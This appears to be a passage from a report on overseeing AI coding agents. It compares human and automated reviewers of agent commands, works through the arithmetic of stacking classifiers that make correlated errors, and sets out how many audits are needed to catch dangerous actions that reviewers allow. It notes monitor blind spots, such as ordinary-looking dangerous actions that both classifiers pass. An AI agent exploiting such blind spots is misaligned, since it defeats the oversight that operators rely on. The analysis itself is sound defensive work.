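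The evidence for having reviewers practise without AI is indirect, because Mitchell and colleagues don't test whether practice restores the ability to catch an agent's mistakes. Practice at writing code may do little for the separate skill of reading someone else's. One day a week without AI also takes up a fifth of a reviewer's time. An organisation could find out whether the practice is worth that time by randomly assigning some reviewers to a regular day without AI and comparing how many planted errors each group catches after six months.

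### Automated reviewers and who checks them

A program can review every action without getting tired. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the planted dangerous commands, compared with 13.6% for the human testers. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways groups of interacting agents can fail. Only automation is likely to keep up with such groups.

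On harder cases, Turan's guard could catch every dangerous action only by also sending nearly every safe one for review. A stronger language model did slightly better, but the improvement was so small that it could reflect disagreement about the labels. Mitchell and colleagues would use automated checks mainly for properties that don't require judgement, such as whether a command deletes anything outside the project folder.

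Adding a tired person to a good classifier achieves little. If the classifier misses 11% of dangerous commands and a person catches 13.6% of those, the combined detection rate rises only from 89% to about 90.5%. A second classifier that also catches 89% could raise it to nearly 99%, but only if the two make unrelated mistakes. If the second misses half of the commands the first misses, the combined rate is 94.5%. Classifiers built on the same language model, or on the same model as the agent, may well miss the same commands.

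People can test an automated reviewer with planted errors far more thoroughly than they can test each other, because the testing causes no resentment and a program can judge thousands of examples in an afternoon. However, its score may not predict how well it catches the agent's real mistakes, and developers would have to repeat the tests whenever the agent or the reviewer changes.

Someone therefore still has to audit the actions that the automated reviewer allows, and this gets harder as the reviewer improves. If the agent makes one dangerous error per 1,000 actions and the reviewer blocks 89% of them, about one allowed action in 9,000 is dangerous. An auditor who never misses an error would need about 27,200 random checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one, and an auditor who spots half of them would need twice as many. Auditors can save effort by concentrating on irreversible actions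 and on cases where two automated reviewers disagree. But both methods will miss a dangerous action that looks ordinary and that both reviewers allow, so auditors also need to check some of the ordinary-looking actions that both reviewers allow.
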